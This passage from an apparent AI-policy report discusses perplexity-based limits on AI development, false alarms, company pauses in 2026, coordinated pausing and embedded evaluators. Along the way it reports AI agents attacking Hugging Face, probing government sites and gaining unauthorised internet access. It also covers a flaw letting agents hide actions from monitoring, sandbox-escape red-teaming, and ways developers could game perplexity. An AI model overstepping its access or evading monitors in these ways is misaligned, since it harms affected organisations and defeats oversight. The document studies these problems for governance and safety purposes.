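Other fields have parts of this system. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within fixed times, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency. The paper also cites experiments based on climate change, in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When the players don't know where the danger point is, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it and understand the stakes.

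Companies could file plans they don't intend to follow. The paper suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, public computing power or access to government contracts. It also suggests making companies post bonds that they forfeit if they ignore their own triggers. If a company would gain $50 million by ignoring a trigger and had a 50% chance of being caught, the bond would have to be at least $100 million to deter it. The paper also concedes that companies tend to resist written triggers because vagueness gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

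A registry would have helped only partly in July 2026. OpenAI and Hugging Face could have agreed beforehand whom to call and which records to keep, but OpenAI could not have learned from any filed plan that the agents were its own. A registry would probably be most useful after a company has identified a problem. Its rivals then need to know whether they should stop too, which requires them to measure the same thing.

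### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave the correct ones the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the right words is one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a random guess among four equally likely words. Its log-perplexity is ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that gives one right word a probability of one half and the next a probability of one eighth also has a perplexity of 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

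Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and its developers reward success. Perplexity measures only the result of the first stage.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and a basis for shared safety standards. He argued that later techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. On 22 November he published OpenAI's scores, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. The last two columns below convert his main figures, assuming natural logarithms.

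| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A later model: major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

The differences look small, but OpenAI's models have recently begun to cover them much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to the models' scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but takes less than five months at the recent one, which leaves little time for any group hoping to agree on a limit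 in that range.

Some of the acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured it. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, but doubts that it is.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki asked developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin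 (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Pachocki's proposal is about half complete as a trigger. It has a capability, a candidate measurement and a required action, which is to go no further. But *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. He also does not say who would decide whether a company has crossed it. The test for resuming is a milestone that is still undefined. This is probably the most important omission, because a company eager to continue will find it easy to believe that its monitoring has improved enough.

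Perplexity does have advantages over the obvious alternatives. Developers can dispute whether a model is "safe", and benchmarks stop being useful once models become too capable for them. Computing power is easier to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to capability as training grows more efficient. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. These included models that advanced the frontier, so a limit set at that amount of computing would have missed them.

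Pachocki acknowledged four weaknesses. Companies use different test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. A score doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability. It also leaves out progress made after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, which depends on how predictable text can be, so near that floor a very small drop could mean a large gain in intelligence. Without a known link between scores and dangerous abilities, it is hard to choose a score as the trigger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

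### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but raised three objections to a limit based on loss. It does not register gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can move the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. And it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. (Reinforcement learning rewards results, so when the checks are weak it can also reward cheating.)

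To support the first objection, Kaplan compares loss with a capability score that combines many benchmarks into one number. The Japanese news summary *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) tabulates these figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on capability.

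The capability score also has problems. Anthropic adapted it from the public index of Epoch AI, a research group, but most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the score or compare it directly with Epoch's public scores. Each company has proposed a measure it already uses, which is a good reason to have someone else do the measuring, even if both proposals are sincere.

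Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures relate more directly to the dangers people worry about. But having more measures also gives companies more to argue over, and somebody has to decide what happens when only one exceeds its limit.

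Kaplan's figures also show why it matters when models are measured. The curve includes three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic has not released. Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that one internal model scores 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A trigger that applied only at release would miss that internal model.

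### How much a perplexity limit would slow things down

If companies stopped lowering perplexity, their models would still improve through later training. Ivanov estimated by how much in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, measured the perplexity of each one's base model, and fitted a line predicting capability from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch's public index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%, so a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or ordinary web text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's use of code distorts its figures.

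Even half may be optimistic. Ivanov's models come from a period when companies were free to improve pretraining, whereas under a limit they would move staff and computing power to whatever the limit left open. He is also unsure that the result carries over to the leading closed models. The history of OpenAI's models suggests that a limit's effect also depends heavily on timing. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on perplexity, though it came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have done little to slow OpenAI before 2026. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that AI laws relied on progress coming from larger pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods. Pretraining has since sped up again, and rules aimed only at the newer methods would have missed that.

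*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes two more problems, the first of which is that developers could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but cheating can be subtler. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69. Its developer could raise that to 0.82 by training it to give one token in a hundred a probability of one in a million, which would hide about ten months of progress at the recent rate. To detect this, auditors would need to read the training methods and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to see what it could do.

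The other problem is overhang, which is progress that companies make during a limit but do not use. If researchers kept finding improvements at the 2026 rate through a six-month limit, log-perplexity could fall by about 0.08, from 0.78 to 0.70, soon after the limit ended. Someone could also steal the new methods before then. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better pretraining methods as well.

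They still favour the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. A temporary limit buys time, and the overhang makes things worse overall only if the later rush does more harm than the delay did good. Even a first rule that companies can evade provides a starting point for amendments. Their position seems right as long as nobody treats the limit as sufficient. A government that believed perplexity was under control might stop monitoring everything else, and half or more of the progress could continue unnoticed.

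### False alarms

Even a good test will sometimes stop a model that isn't dangerous. If 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, about two-thirds of the models it flags will not be dangerous.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Safe | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The test flags 14 models, and only 4.5 of those, about a third, are dangerous. Most alarms are false even though the test is fairly accurate, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

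If every flag leads to an automatic pause, the companies pause about three times for each dangerous model they stop. If a pause costs C and stopping a dangerous model prevents harm H, the rule is worth having when 4.5H is greater than 14C, or H is more than about 3.1 times C. A possible catastrophe easily meets that standard, but the company bears C, while most of H would fall on other people. *The coordination gap* warns that false positives erode trust in a trigger and create pressure to relax it. If the developers give in and adjust the test so that it flags only 5% of safe models but catches only 70% of dangerous ones, it will flag about 8 models instead of 14. It will also miss 1.5 dangerous models instead of 0.5, and nobody will notice the additional misses until one of those models does harm.

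One way to reduce the delay is to make the first pause automatic but short, and to continue it only if a second test confirms the result. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it flags on average 4.05 of the dangerous models and 0.95 of the safe ones, so about four in five of the remaining alarms are real. With a one-week hold after the first flag and a further twelve weeks after the second, the total delay is 74 weeks, compared with 168 if every first flag led to a twelve-week pause. However, the two tests together miss 0.95 dangerous models, almost twice as many as the first test alone. Their errors also may not be independent, because a model that recognises one test and behaves well may recognise the other.

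The right amount of automation also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 in 100 is dangerous, about 8% of the first test's flags are correct, and long automatic pauses would be hard to defend. If 20 in 100 are dangerous, about 69% are correct. So a rule that seems too quick to pause today's models could suit later ones if more of them are dangerous, even if the test doesn't improve. False alarms also hurt a company less when its rivals share the trigger and pause too, because it loses time without falling behind them.

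## Pausing at a single company

A company needs nobody's agreement to stop its own work. Its managers can halt a training run, cancel a test, bar staff from using a new model, hold back a release, or move engineers from products to security. They can do any of these within hours, and undo them just as fast. Outsiders see little of this, so "pause" could describe anything from a real shutdown to an ordinary gap between two training runs. To judge a pause, they need to know five things:

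- What stopped. A halt to reinforcement learning can leave pretraining, research and sales untouched.
- When it stopped. Without a date, nobody can rule out that the company had little to train that week anyway.
- What kept running. A company loses little if its staff and chips move from a stopped project to a similar one.
- The condition for resuming. A company that resumes when it feels ready cannot fail its own test.
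- Who confirmed that the company had met the condition.

OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed two pauses in 2026. The answers below come mostly from the companies themselves.

| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the strongest models | Higher-risk reinforcement learning; some hacking tests | Pretraining of the next model |
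| Start | No date given | 25 September | After incidents disclosed in July | November |
| Length | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Six days | Several weeks; longer for some training | At least six weeks |
| What kept running | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Security tests using AI agents | Lower-risk training | Research |
| Condition for resuming | More evidence of alignment | Confidence in new safeguards | Manual review or better monitoring | Satisfactory progress by January |
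| Outside confirmation | None reported | None reported | None reported | Not yet due |

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause, a two-week stop, on 18 August, four weeks after it admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking. Straight after the attack, OpenAI had also stopped research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or reach the internet, then let the runs restart one by one. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

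The missing start date caused some confusion. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI "would pause" some training, while Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on the same day that it already had. OpenAI's own wording supports Forlini. In the online thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, commenters complained, with reason, that the company was vague about dates, and speculated that it wanted an excuse for disappointing finances.

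OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they don't, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI also began rewriting its frontier safety policy, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

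OpenAI said that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts whom Fortune consulted estimated the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size and leaves out the cost of the pause itself. The monitoring also requires ongoing computing power, equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models it covers. If OpenAI's supply of computing power stayed fixed, it could run those models about a sixth less. The Deep View reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had also moved a significant amount of computing power and a significant number of researchers to alignment and monitoring.

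The commercial delay was short. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by 8 September OpenAI had begun releasing the model, the first it had rated as a Critical cybersecurity risk. The release began less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pause.

OpenAI announced the second pause as soon as it began. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to have to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not tell the public until 23 October. Before resuming, it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and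 barred internet access during frontier training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use of the strongest models resumed as well, so this pause, though shorter than the first, was wider in that it also covered internal use.

OpenAI alone judged that it had met its condition. The day before OpenAI disclosed the restart, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

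### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI delayed the release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is a large part of what customers pay for in an agent, so OpenAI gave up something of value by delaying the release.

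The delay came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it was useful to look cautious. The timing is therefore weak evidence of the motive. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December.

### What Anthropic froze, and whether anyone followed

On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed that it had paused some work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

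Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also shut down the riskier of the simulated environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

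Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave pretraining researchers security work, and had product teams stop developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. That is a better condition for resuming than either of OpenAI's, although Anthropic itself judged whether a team had met it. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the moves had begun in April, so they were not purely a reaction to the incidents.

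Anthropic itself chose the timing of the winter delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

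No developer has clearly slowed down because another did. Anthropic's summer pauses followed its own incidents and probably began before OpenAI announced anything. Nolan described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause. ABC News reported that Meta also disclosed an autonomous hack that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their summer pauses after much of the work had restarted, so rivals had little chance to respond. In an assurance game, a pause can encourage a rival to slow down only if the rival learns of it in time.

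### What a pause costs in lead

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. If a developer with a six-month lead stops completely for three months while its rival continues, the developer keeps half its lead.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, can be used to convert that time into capability. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's largely software-based tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months, or about 1.8 over three months.

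Suppose the leader's best model can handle 20-hour tasks when a three-month pause begins, and its rival is six months behind.

| | Leader, with a pause | Leader, without a pause | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 hours | 20 hours | 6 hours |
| After 3 months | 20 hours | 36 hours | 11 hours |
| After 6 months | 36 hours | 63 hours | 20 hours |

Without a pause, the leader's models always handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as the rival's. After the pause, the ratio is 1.8 and stays there once both companies are working again. If each of the real pauses had stopped all progress, OpenAI would have missed about 9% growth in task length during its two-week pause and about 4% during its six-day pause, and Anthropic would have missed about 30% during its six-week pause.

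Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reason, which is that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A complete six-week stop would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, or about 15% of a nine-month lead.

However, none of the pauses was a complete stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues, and the later training run can presumably use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime. If Lifland is right, the delay will barely reduce Anthropic's lead or give the world more time.

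Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Lifland estimates that if the rule stayed in force while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Although the wait sounds like a smaller measure than delaying a single training run, it may do more, because it recurs with each such model and slows the research that produces the next one.

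The lead calculation also assumes that the rival's pace stays the same. A rival that can copy published results may catch up faster than its own research would allow, so the leader may have less of a lead than it thinks. But a leader that pauses may also publish less. If a third of the rival's progress came from copying, and it had nothing to copy during the three-month pause, it would gain only two months and the leader would keep four months of its six-month lead. Rivals can copy safety methods too, which is a good reason for a company to publish those even if it keeps its other research secret.

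A pause is worth the lost lead only if the company uses the time well. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research needs two years to catch up, so a three-month pause would close an eighth of the gap and a two-week pause only about a fiftieth. Moving staff to safety work closes the gap faster and keeps helping after training resumes, so the reassignments at both companies may matter more than the pauses.

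### Whether the pauses changed anything

On an optimistic reading, companies have shown they can stop even when it hurts their business. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI had never paused development for safety reasons. In September it stopped training within hours of disclosing a problem, and then held back a model on the eve of its conference. Altman said in August that the whole field would need shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, but nine months later it delayed a training run on its own. Pausing may also hurt companies less than they fear, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the delay.

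On a pessimistic reading, the pauses were too short and too partial to change the course of development. OpenAI released its most dangerous model yet within weeks of the first pause. That pause also didn't fully solve the problem it was meant to solve. In August OpenAI described new controls to isolate its riskier work from the internet, but in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI was still introducing the controls in August, so they may not have covered that model. Mills and Sabin write of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step, but told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

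The pessimists are probably right about speed. METR's estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time came after three of the four pauses had ended and shows no sign of a slowdown, though pauses this short would be hard to detect in such a measure. The optimists have a better case on safeguards. The monitoring, the ban on internet access during frontier training and the staff transfers outlasted the pauses, so they could count as course corrections if the companies keep them.

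Neither company has yet paused long enough to let a rival overtake it. Anthropic may have to consider doing so in January. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei has said the company could extend its delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress". Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could tell the public whether the promised security work is complete before the training run starts.

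## Agreeing to slow down among rival companies

A company that pauses alone gives up part of its lead. If its rivals pause for the same length of time, it keeps its lead, so even a company that wants to win has reason to prefer an agreement. But each company needs a way to check that the others are complying, and competition law can make such an agreement illegal.

### Coordinated pausing

The idea of a joint pause that starts with a test result goes back to 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a dangerous finding at one developer should stop similar work at all of them. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

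1. Developers or outsiders test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and withholds related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
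4. The first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

This pause starts only when a test finds something, and it can happen more than once, unlike the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested that March. A developer can restrict access to an existing model only if it still controls that model. Participants would therefore have to stop letting people download the weights of frontier models, which would probably keep out any company whose strategy depends on doing so.

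Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What binds developers | Who decides when work resumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer | Nobody checks, and a single developer that ignores the pressure could cause the harm |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with financial penalties | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on; the contract may also break competition law |
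| Shared auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Developers may refuse to give one organisation so much power |
| Legal requirement | A law | A regulator | Laws take time to pass, and companies lobby to weaken them |

They considered the shared auditor the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept, and thought that developers should eventually face a legal requirement. A shared auditor applies the same tests to everyone and can pass on a warning without the rivals talking to each other. However, an auditor has to provoke the behaviour it is looking for, which can itself be dangerous, as when agents taking a test of this kind broke into Hugging Face.

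Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leading company could falsely report a danger to hold back its rivals. If there were several auditors, a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test because the resulting pause would give it time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose making the testing transparent and protecting whistleblowers, since faking a dangerous result would probably take several teams, any of which might expose it.

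A shared trigger also multiplies false alarms. At the earlier example's rate of 14 flags per 100 models, a company that tested two models a year would pause because of its own results about once every three and a half years. If six such companies all paused whenever any of their models was flagged, each would pause about 1.7 times a year. The shared threshold therefore has to be much higher than one a company might set for itself. Alaga and Schuett wanted pauses to be rare but left others to set the threshold.

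They also didn't define what makes two models "similar", which would have mattered in July 2026. Anthropic later reported four cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. If Claude was similar to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's discovery should have stopped work at Anthropic too under their scheme. The companies' actions that summer were closest to the voluntary version, as each disclosed its own incidents and decided when to pause.

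### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan with three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
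- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are worth studying, he said, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

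The democracies would struggle to gain that extra time on their own. Amodei accepts that their companies can't slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers without falling behind. If that lead is nine months, Chinese developers keep their present pace, and American companies progress at half speed, the lead would last 18 months. The Americans would make nine months' worth of progress in that time, so the slowdown would gain nine months. Gaining two years would require a longer lead or China's agreement.

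The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour later Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Berkowitz observed that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

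ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman as explaining that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures have significant costs. By that definition, a company is pacing if it spends anything on safety, so it could hardly break the promise. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown altogether.

| Company | Response to the plan | What followed by early December |
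|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Brought in outside evaluators; signed the White House Accord; delayed a training run |
| OpenAI | Altman endorsed it | Paused some training for six days; brought in outside assessors; signed the accord; proposed limits based on perplexity |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed its direction | Signed the accord |
| xAI | Musk endorsed it | Signed the accord |
| Meta | Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown | Signed the accord |

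Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have given up any development time. The plan's first step has progressed further than the other two, probably because a company can take it alone.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator can help an agreement hold because a company is less likely to cheat if it expects others to find out. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two companies that both slow get 3 each, and one that races alone gets 4. Suppose both have promised to slow, and an evaluator has a probability v of exposing a company that secretly races. If the cheater is exposed, the other company races too, and the cheater gets only 2. The expected payoff from cheating is therefore 4(1 − v) + 2v, or 4 − 2v. When v is above one half, this is less than the 3 a company gets by keeping its promise.

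Evaluators have to catch most breaches of the agreement, though not all, and catch them quickly. At the recent pace of progress, a company caught after four months of cheating would have more than doubled the length of task its AI can complete, and it would keep that gain.

Amodei meant access close to that of an employee. Evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that they would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and could publish without the company's editorial control. Unlike the investigators who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, permanent evaluators can watch a model develop during training, and they may hear about a problem before anyone has decided whether to call it an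 incident.

The known placements are at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Where | Size or length | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, from October | Assess risks, including how far AI is speeding up research |
| Accenture, a consulting company | Anthropic | Part of a five-year investment | Test models and safeguards; assess alignment |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice |
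| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; test its monitoring |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not stated | Study what happens inside models during training |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, as an evaluator, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

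#### The right to publish

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. The first real test of the arrangement came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty.

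METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it did so. When a committee of the British parliament asked for the missing material, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused and acknowledged that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

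Anthropic is right that evidence detailed enough to convince a rival that Anthropic is keeping a promise may also help the rival catch up. One solution is an evaluator who works inside both companies and tells each only whether the other has complied. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, it was the only organisation that Alaga and Schuett thought could serve as a shared auditor. It still lacks the powers they had in mind, since neither company has announced that METR may order it to pause or tell it to stop because of something METR found at the other.

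#### OpenAI's narrower version

In September Altman promised evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced more limited access. The assessors look at particular questions for a fixed time, and OpenAI decides with each of them what they need to see. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could easily discourage an employee who wants to report a problem quietly.

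Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI are better than its access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its own work as essential. Transluce also published its staff's working conditions before they began, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

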